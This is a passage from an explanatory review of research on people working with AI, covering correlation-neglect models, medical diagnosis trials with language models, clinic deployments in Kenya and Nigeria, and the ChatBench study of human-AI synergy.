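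loss = 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*² = (*T* + 2λτ_A)/*T*², where τ_A is the AI's precision.

| Overlap (λ) | Loss if the person combines correctly | Loss with correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| 0.7 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.199 | 0.216 |

At an overlap of 0.5, the pair still outperforms both the person alone (0.200) and the AI alone. At 0.7 the person no longer gains from the AI, and at 0.9 they do worse with it than alone. As overlap rises, the AI has less to add, which raises the loss even for someone who combines the two readings perfectly, and the person counts more of the evidence twice.

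In this model, adding any AI improves on the person alone if less than half of the AI's evidence is familiar. With more overlap, the AI must exceed a minimum precision before it helps. In the example, that minimum is 5 × (2λ − 1), which is 4 at an overlap of 0.9. An AI with that precision matches the person, so using it alone would work just as well. With an overlap of 0.9 or more, this pair therefore cannot achieve synergy at any level of AI ability.

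### Why automation wins in the model

Suppose the AI's precision improves to 20 while the person's stays at 4, with an overlap of 0.2. The total *T* is now 25, and the pair's loss falls to 0.053. But the AI alone has a loss of 1/21, or 0.048, so the person's involvement makes the result worse.

This example is at the limit of what the model allows. A fifth of the AI's evidence equals all of the person's, so the person knows nothing that the AI does not, and even a perfect reasoner could only match the AI. But the AI overtakes the pair well before that point. At the same overlap, it does so at a precision of about 12.9, when more than a third of the person's evidence is still new to the AI, because the person loses more by double-counting the shared evidence than they add with the new evidence.

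Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms people working with AI whenever AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. As the AI improves, its own loss shrinks, and so does the value of anything the person can add. But the person keeps mixing in their own estimate as if none of it were already part of the AI's, and so double-counts information, which an AI working alone never does.

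This conclusion depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the person never learns how much the two opinions overlap. Someone who combined them correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, and would do better if they had evidence of their own. The model also assumes that the person's knowledge and the overlap stay fixed as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify a stable overlap by assuming that a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool. New sensors or a change in what people pay attention to would alter the overlap, and Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss. The model measures only accuracy, so it leaves out accountability and the need for someone to notice when the software fails.

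The person in the model also trusts the AI exactly as much as its precision warrants, whereas the radiologists gave it far too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and added this second error. Its decision-maker has a level of awareness of the overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and a level of trust, which multiplies the weight given to the AI's evidence and is neutral at 1.

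The extended model again has three regions, in which the most accurate option is the person alone, the AI alone or the pair. When overlap is high and the person ignores it, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate, because it gives them more evidence to count twice. Trusting the AI too little can then help by limiting the double-counting, so a weak AI does harm in fewer situations. But the person also makes too little use of a strong AI, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the study, suggests warning people about the AI where correlation neglect is severe and encouraging them to use the AI where the neglect is mild.

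Kong and colleagues also estimated the two errors from records of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two language models from 2024. Much like the radiologists, the participants gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the proper weight. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was more accurate alone than when paired with a person. The researchers calculate that correct trust would have added about 2.6 points to the pair's accuracy with GPT-4o, but almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They could not measure correlation neglect well, because there was too little overlap in this task to gauge people's awareness of it.

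### The no free lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed formula can safely replace people's judgement in combining opinions if it uses only the partners' probabilities. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and two or more calibrated agents, human or artificial. When a calibrated agent gives a 70% chance of "yes", for example, the answer is "yes" in 70% of those cases.

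A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a single yes or no. Peng and colleagues define two properties:

- A strategy is reliable if, in every possible setting with calibrated agents, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent.
- A strategy is non-collaborative if it always gives the answer of one particular agent, whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If that agent says exactly 50%, the strategy may give either answer, but it must always be the same one.

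The theorem states: "Every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative."

An invented example with 115 cases shows how reasonable rules can fail:

| Cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 10 | 33% | 90% | No |
| 10 | 90% | 33% | No |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | Yes |

Both partners are calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability of "yes" on 100 cases, of which 90 are "yes", and a 33% probability on 15 cases, of which 5 are "yes". Working alone, each is right on 100 of the 115 cases. If they average their probabilities or follow whoever is more confident, they answer "yes" on all 20 cases where they disagree. The correct answer in all 20 is "no", so the pair gets only 90 cases right.

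A rule that answered "no" whenever they disagreed would get 110 right, but no one could work this out from the probabilities alone, and the same rule would fail in another setting. A calibrated agent can tell how often it is right overall, but not how often it is right when its partner disagrees. The exception is when it says 0% or 100%, because then it is never wrong, whatever its partner thinks. This suggests that one partner could safely decide while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, although 95% confidence would not be enough.

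Synergy is possible under the theorem, but a rule that sometimes achieves it must do worse than the weaker partner in other settings. According to Peng and colleagues, this can be avoided if the partners' judgements are known to be independent, or if there are records of how both partners did on past cases. Judgements based on the same X-ray are not independent, so radiologists and AIs need the records, which learning to defer relies on.

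### Dividing the readings instead

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate what would happen if each patient were assigned, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best assignment depends on the cost of a missed finding compared with the cost of the radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI would decide the cases in which its prediction is confident, and radiologists would get the uncertain ones, where seeing the prediction misleads them. The most accurate division would produce fewer errors than having radiologists read everything unaided, and would save $4.90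 of a radiologist's time per patient.

By the same calculation, people who combine evidence correctly should instead see the AI's prediction in most cases when a missed finding would do serious harm. Dividing the work therefore compensates for the two errors, and better training could make it less necessary. As with the photographs, the calculation does not show how people would perform if they received only the cases the AI could not settle.

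The Swedish MASAI trial tested a mix of divided work and AI assistance in real breast screening of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

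| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's criterion for showing that screening with AI was not worse, but did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

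MASAI showed human augmentation but could not test for synergy, because the AI never read mammograms alone. The AI's sorting saved work because most mammograms needed one reader instead of two. The additional cancers detected are harder to attribute, because the AI both chose which mammograms got a second reader and showed the readers where to look.

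## Physicians who diagnose with a language model

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw a probability from the AI but could not ask about it. A physician who uses a language model can describe the whole patient, ask for reasons and disagree, which gives each more chances to correct the other. Two randomised trials tested physicians working with a language model on the same written cases. In 2023, access to OpenAI's GPT-4 hardly changed physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher. About a year later, physicians gained 7 to 10 percentage points when they followed a set procedure for comparing their opinion with the AI's, which brought them close to the AI's score but not above it.

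### GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in specialist training. Half were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works and search engines, and the other half used only those usual resources. Nobody received training in writing prompts.

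The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes, which are short written accounts of a patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The vignettes described real patients, and nobody had ever published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each vignette, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded up to 19 points:

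- 3 for plausible diagnoses;
- 12 for the findings for and against them;
- 2 for the final diagnosis;
- 2 for the next steps.

Nearly two-thirds of the points reward a thorough account of the evidence, which language models produce easily. A score of 76% therefore does not mean that a physician diagnosed 76% of patients correctly.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also gave GPT-4 each vignette three times without a physician, and its median score was 92%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, although the confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30, because there were so few answers.

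According to every surviving chat log, the physicians did try the chatbot. Goh and colleagues suspect that the prompts mattered. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts and entered it with the full vignette, whereas the physicians asked whatever they liked. The 92% therefore measures GPT-4's performance with a good prompt and all the facts. Many physicians may never have seen an answer of that quality, so the trial cannot show how often they rejected one.

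### Two opinions and a synthesis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, kept the vignettes and the scoring but changed the interaction. They wrote detailed instructions that turned GPT-4 into an assistant with a fixed procedure:

1. The physician and the AI each assess the case.
2. The AI combines the two assessments in a table, which shows who proposed each diagnosis, where they disagree, and what speaks for and against each option.
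3. The physician can discuss any of this with the AI.
4. The physician submits the final answer.

The physician had authority over the answer throughout, but the researchers varied whether the physician or the AI went first. In the physician-first group, 43 people answered with conventional resources, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the assistant. In the AI-first group, 27 people pasted the vignette straight away and read the AI's assessment before forming their own. They could then choose whether to ask for the synthesis.

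| Source of the answers | Average score | Cases scored |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | 146 |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 146 |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The 75% comes from the physician-first group's initial answers, not from a separate control group, so the rise to 82% includes any improvement a second look at the case would have brought without AI. The AI-first result does not have this problem, because those physicians answered only once. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance.

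The 87% for the AI alone is an average, like the other scores in the table. Everett and colleagues also report a median of 89.5%, which they round to 90% in their abstract. The average is the right figure to compare with the physicians' averages, but it may slightly understate the AI's ability because the AI proposed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted only the first three.

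Both groups of physicians were augmented, but neither outperformed the AI alone, so the trial did not show synergy. The remaining differences between their scores and the AI's were small enough to be due to chance.

The gains were larger on the final diagnosis and next steps, the four points that matter most for what happens to a patient. In the physician-first group, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest, so about one case got worse for every four that improved. The gains were also bigger than the losses, with 29 cases rising by two points or more and only one falling by as much as two.

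### How each partner influenced the other

People tend to anchor, meaning they stay close to the first answer they encounter. Everett and colleagues expected this of physicians who read the AI's assessment before making their own, but they noticed in the transcripts that the AI was anchoring too.

To measure this, the researchers took 29 cases from each group. When the physician had answered first, the AI's list of five diagnoses contained all three of the physician's in 48% of cases. They then compared physicians' lists with AI lists from the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen anyone's answer. All three diagnoses matched in only one of 29 cases (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

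The assistant's instructions told it to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but it received both in the same message. A physician who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation is therefore showing correlation neglect. The evidence is limited, since the 58 cases came from two vignettes and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the transcripts. The AI may also have listed some of the physician's diagnoses to criticise them rather than endorse them.

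This kind of anchoring should be easy to prevent. Software could have the AI assess the vignette before it receives the physician's answer, and hide its assessment until the physician has answered.

The evidence that physicians anchored on the AI is less direct. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1 to 16). Staying close to the AI's answer would produce this result, because the AI was usually right on these vignettes. It would lower the score on cases that the AI gets wrong, but six vignettes are too few to show how often that would happen.

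### Whether the design caused the gain

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to the design of the interaction rather than to a better model. They point out that scores were almost the same in both trials for physicians with conventional resources (74% and 75%) and for the AI alone (medians of 92% and 89.5%).

But physicians were not randomly assigned between the ordinary chatbot and the new assistant. The later participants also had more practice, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2023. The size of the gap between the trials is uncertain too. The 2023 gain of 2 points is compatible with a true gain of up to 8, and the physician-first gain of about 7 points is compatible with one as low as 4.

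In a companion trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five vignettes about treatment and testing decisions. Those with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot scored 43.0%, those without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The adjusted gain of 6.5 points is about as large as the physician-first gain, which is another reason to doubt that the physician-first gain came from its special design. However, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, and choosing a treatment is a different task from making a diagnosis.

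It is also unclear which part of the new procedure helped. A third of the physician-first group wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, yet all of these physicians changed some answers after reading its assessment. The AI left out the synthesis in 10% of physician-first cases, and the synthesis was optional in the AI-first group. A simpler explanation is that the assistant gave every physician a complete answer based on the complete vignette, which the ordinary chatbot did only if the physician asked properly. A trial could test this by showing every physician the AI's full answer and only half of them the synthesis. Everett and colleagues describe their own trial as exploratory.

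### Right answers that physicians reject

A study with a newer model shows more precisely why physicians working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After answering each one, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an assistant based on Meta's Llama 4 Scout that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

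The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, a large augmentation. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying its answers. They kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA gave a wrong one, but rejected CORA's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong. Synergy would have required the first count to exceed the second.

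The counts also show no joint-process gain. Physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes, each time by adopting CORA's right answer. In the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician found the right answer after reading CORA's sources.

The sources had a strong influence on whether physicians changed their minds:

| Situation | Sources seemed to support CORA | Sources did not seem to support CORA |
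|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking sources was a sensible strategy, because CORA was right far more often when its sources seemed to support it. But the strategy failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer, and physicians then usually abandoned a correct one. The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so physicians may have judged a source supportive partly because CORA's answer had already convinced them.

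### Members of the public with a chatbot

Unlike physicians, most patients don't know which symptoms matter and can't judge a list of diagnoses. In a trial led from Oxford University, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how this affects patients' use of language models (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any other source they liked.

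| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models received the full scenario when tested alone, but in the conversations they had only the information people gave them.

People left out symptoms when they described their condition to the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but often among several others, and many people left it out of their final answer. The models' advice also varied with small differences in wording. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down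 in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The results were better when the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, also played by a language model. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would therefore have missed much of the problem. A model that was better at inferring what someone else knows might detect what a person has left out and prompt them for it.

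Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a system that takes this initiative. Google's AMIE, based on the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before their urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE chose its questions based on what information was still missing, then summarised the patient's account and invited corrections before suggesting diagnoses. The patient's physician received the transcript and a summary.

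AMIE's list contained the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and a supervising physician who watched each conversation never had to stop one. In blinded ratings, its diagnoses were about as good as the physicians', but the physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. These results suggest that an AI can get the information it needs if it leads the interview. The study does not show that patients could have managed without a physician, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, mental health problems and people without a computer. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the transcript helped the physicians diagnose anyone.

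### Trials in working clinics

Written vignettes leave out much of a physician's work, but language models have also done well alone on real records. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, OpenAI's o1 model identified the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases, using only what was known when the patient arrived. Two physicians scored 55.3% and 50%. The study did not test physicians and the model working together.

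The largest trial of such pairs in everyday care took place at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma. The assistant read the medical record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. Officers did not have to ask for the advice and could ignore it.

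Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. Failure included outcomes such as persistent symptoms or a need for emergency care. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but too few to detect a modest improvement.

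The written records did improve. A panel of physicians was more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate in the assistant group. This agrees with an earlier non-randomised study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same clinic network. That study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI.

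The officers' response to serious warnings may help explain why better records did not clearly lead to better health. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28%. The officers' authority to disregard the AI probably blocked good advice more often than bad advice.

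In Nigeria, the language model's advice was less reliable. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

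The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the AI helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little or no improvement, although they had found errors in 64% of the original plans. Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients without meeting them rated the revised plans clearly higher. They may have recognised long-term risks that the treating physicians underestimated, or missed things that only someone in the room could know. Either way, ratings based on written notes can differ from ratings based on seeing the patient, and the two vignette trials relied entirely on written answers.

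Abaluck and colleagues also found that workers chose among the AI's suggestions only slightly better than at random. Workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all recommendations that would have done so. Incomplete notes explain part of the AI's poor advice. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

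## People who answer questions in conversation with a chatbot

People who discussed exam questions with a chatbot became more accurate, by an estimated 16 to 24 percentage points, unlike the members of the public who took medical scenarios to one. Some of this gain may have come from the discussion rather than from copying the chatbot's answers. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because the chatbots could solve many of the questions they supposedly failed. With the better of the two chatbots, people scored lower than the chatbot did alone.

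### The experiment

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test for language models. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, all in one subject. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer.

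Chang and colleagues randomly gave each person either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. They also randomly chose who had to commit to an answer before opening the chat and who could go straight to the chatbot. People couldn't copy and paste questions, so they had to type them out or rephrase them.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After allowing for differences between people and questions, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap, so it is not clear that GPT-4o was the better partner, although it scored 32 points higher than Llama when each answered alone.

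### Two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann's statistical model gives each person two abilities, θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with the AI. Each question has a difficulty β, which changes by an amount γ when people have the AI, because a chatbot helps more with some questions than with others. The chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

- alone: *f*(θ − β)
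- with the AI: *f*(κ − β − γ)

where *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The difference between κ and θ is what a person gains from the AI. It reflects the AI's knowledge as well as the person's skill in writing prompts, questioning the replies and deciding whether to believe them.

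Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, face a question with a difficulty of 0.5 that is equally difficult with or without the AI (γ = 0).

| | θ | κ | Chance alone | Chance with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 1.2 | 62% | 67% |
| Ben | 0.0 | 1.8 | 38% | 79% |

Ana knows the subject better, but Ben gains more from the chatbot and outperforms her when both use it. An employer who chose between them based on a test taken without AI would pick the wrong person for a job done with AI.

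Many people answered each question, so the statistical model can separate a question's difficulty from a participant's ability. But three solo questions provide little information about any one person, and Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole group. A model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, which suggests that people's rankings change a good deal when they start working with AI.

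The abilities are probably more closely related than the correlation of 0.34 implies. Among people who had answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely, the correlation was 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79). At that correlation, differences in solo ability would account for about 41% of the variation in κ, compared with 12% at 0.34. Even at the top of the interval, 38% would remain unexplained.

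People who were weaker alone gained more from the AI, partly because stronger people had less room to improve on a multiple-choice test. Solo ability mattered about half as much with the AI as without it. The part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability helped more on questions that the AI was good at. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these findings could reconcile conflicting studies on whether AI narrows or widens skill gaps. Subject knowledge matters less with AI, but a better AI gives a larger advantage to people who are good at working with it.

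### Whether people copied the answers

Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" to mean roughly joint-process gain, though their definition also includes choosing well between the person's answer and the AI's. They do not use it to mean that the pair does better than the better partner would alone.

If people only copied the AI's answers, they should not improve on questions that the AI cannot solve. Riedl and Weidmann therefore separated the questions that each model usually got right alone from those it usually got wrong. People improved on both kinds. For a person with a 50% chance of being right alone, the average gain would raise that chance to 80% on questions the model usually got right and 69% on those it usually got wrong. People who gained more on one kind also tended to gain more on the other.

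A second test used 3,038 answers from people who had committed to an answer before chatting. It measured how well the correctness of a person's first answer and whether the AI usually solved the question predicted whether the final answer was right. A method called partial information decomposition divided the predictive information into what both facts provide, what only one provides, and what is available only from knowing both together. People's first answers had a strong influence, and some of the information came only from the combination, whereas simple copying should have made the AI's record the best predictor.

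Riedl and Weidmann point out that this last part would be positive even if people changed their answers without any idea of who was right. They therefore examined 1,395 cases in which only one partner was right. Someone who keeps their own answer 60% of the time, regardless of who is right, will keep 60% of their right answers and adopt 40% of the AI's right answers. These two shares add up to 100% whatever the rate. In the data they added up to 147%, so people had some sense of whom to believe. This is appropriate reliance, but people were still only choosing between two ready answers.

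A more serious weakness of both tests is that they use AI scores recorded when the models could reply only with a letter, whereas the chatbots could write out their reasoning. When Chang and colleagues gave the models the full questions and let them answer freely, GPT-4o's score on high-school mathematics rose from 49% to 85%, and Llama's on elementary mathematics from 43% to 88%. So in a chat, the AI could often solve many of the questions that Riedl and Weidmann counted as beyond it, and people may have copied those answers too. In a pilot of the experiment, 63 of the 66 answers that people corrected after chatting matched the chatbot's.

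Joint-process gain is possible even when the answers match, because a person's messages may have led the chatbot to the right answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a person and a model got right together, but that the model alone solved in fewer than 10% of 50 attempts, even when it could answer freely. In nearly half of these conversations the chatbot had given the right answer, and in about a tenth it did so only after giving an unclear or wrong one. In these cases, the exchange plausibly produced something new. But Chang and colleagues selected conversations that ended in a right answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

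The best evidence comes from another analysis by Riedl and Weidmann, which does use the free-answer scores. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, pairs scored 4.6 points higher (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following whichever partner was more accurate on that question. People with high collaborative ability did even better, scoring 7 points higher than a pair would have if it had been right whenever either partner would have been right alone.

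No method of choosing between ready answers could produce that result. But the interval for the 7 points runs from 0.2 to 13.5, and the result applies only to hard questions and skilled collaborators. It also depends on the statistical model, because no one in this analysis answered the same question both alone and with the AI.

### Comparison with the better partner

The free-answer scores also change the comparison with the AI alone. The averages below weight each subject by its number of questions, so they differ slightly from Riedl and Weidmann's.

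| | People alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free answer | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 39% | 64% | 69–73% |

People working with GPT-4o scored higher than the model did alone when it could answer only with a letter, but about nine points lower than it did alone when it could answer freely. GPT-4o improved people's performance, but there was no synergy, in the sense of the pair outperforming the better partner.

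On average, people with Llama outperformed both people alone and Llama alone. Most of this advantage came from their different strengths. People alone scored 79% on moral questions and Llama alone scored 49%, while Llama did at least as well as people in the other subjects. Giving the moral questions to people and the rest to Llama would have scored about 70% overall, much the same as the conversations did.

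Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o that ended in a wrong answer, although GPT-4o had solved the same question in all 50 of its solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these people had not restated the question closely in their first message, and they often left out something essential.

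Bean and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario.

Participants could have avoided many of these failures by pasting in the questions, so the ban on pasting may exaggerate the loss. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a problem in mind but no text to paste. This describes a patient with symptoms fairly well, but it fits a student with a worksheet less well.

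### Theory of mind in people's messages

People work better in human teams if they are good at theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent knows, believes and intends. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether this also applies to working with a chatbot. They used GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to rate everything a person wrote to the chatbot about each question on a scale from 0 (no signs of theory of mind) to 5 (several signs).

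Signs of theory of mind included users telling the chatbot what they already knew, asking it to check their reasoning and pointing out a possible mistake. Messages scored low if they asked about "this question" without saying what it was, or consisted of keywords, as if typed into a search engine.

Suppose someone is asked which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. A message low in theory of mind might be "what number rounds to 500". A message high in it might be "Which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 doesn't round to 500 to the nearest hundred? I think it's 458 because it's well below 500. Is that right?" The longer message gives the chatbot the options, which it could not otherwise see, and reveals a misunderstanding that the chatbot can correct.

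People whose messages showed more theory of mind did better with the AI. Theory of mind was linked more strongly to results with the AI than to solo results, by 0.65 on the scale used for θ and κ, but the interval (0.02 to 1.26) barely excludes zero. A narrower rating that ignored greetings and other friendliness gave a clearer difference of 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57). The link with solo results was also positive (0.40) but not statistically clear, so people who are good at theory of mind may do somewhat better alone too.

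A person's theory of mind also predicted the quality of the chatbot's replies, but their solo ability did not. The same person received slightly better replies on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual, which a fixed trait such as general experience with chatbots cannot explain.

A simpler explanation is that complete messages get better replies, whether or not the writer has thought about what the chatbot knows. The message about rounding would help for this reason alone. The link became stronger when Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the length, number, complexity and spelling of messages, but these are crude measures of whether a message contains the necessary facts. They acknowledge that their data cannot show that theory of mind causes better results. An experiment could settle this by training a random half of participants to consider what the chatbot does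 not know.

The ratings are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored the chatbot's replies as well as people's messages, so a quirk in its scoring could affect both. To check the theory-of-mind scores, 32 people rated 120 conversations, but individual raters hardly agreed (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper gives a reliability of 0.83 for the combined human ratings. That figure fits an average of 32 ratings per conversation, but each conversation had only about five, for which the same formula gives about 0.43. Scores from different AI models agreed much better, which shows that the scoring is consistent but not that it measures theory of mind.

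### Conversation compared with one-way advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI but did not let them ask it questions. Participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of these data, 283 people worked alone and 1,338 saw the AI's answer and its confidence before answering, some with an explanation as well.

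| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from people alone where the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change from people alone where the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

People with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, so these pairs achieved synergy. Riedl and Weidmann calculate that the advantage would probably hold for other reviews but might not for other LSAT questions. All of the gain came from questions the AI got right. On each of the 23 questions it got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

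One-way advice on the reviews therefore produced synergy, with no sign of joint-process gain. People and the AI were about equally accurate on the reviews and made different mistakes, so the advice could make the pair more accurate than either alone. Conversations with GPT-4o in *ChatBench* may have produced joint-process gain but no synergy, because GPT-4o was so much more accurate than the people that an unclear message could lower the pair's accuracy by more than the conversation raised it.

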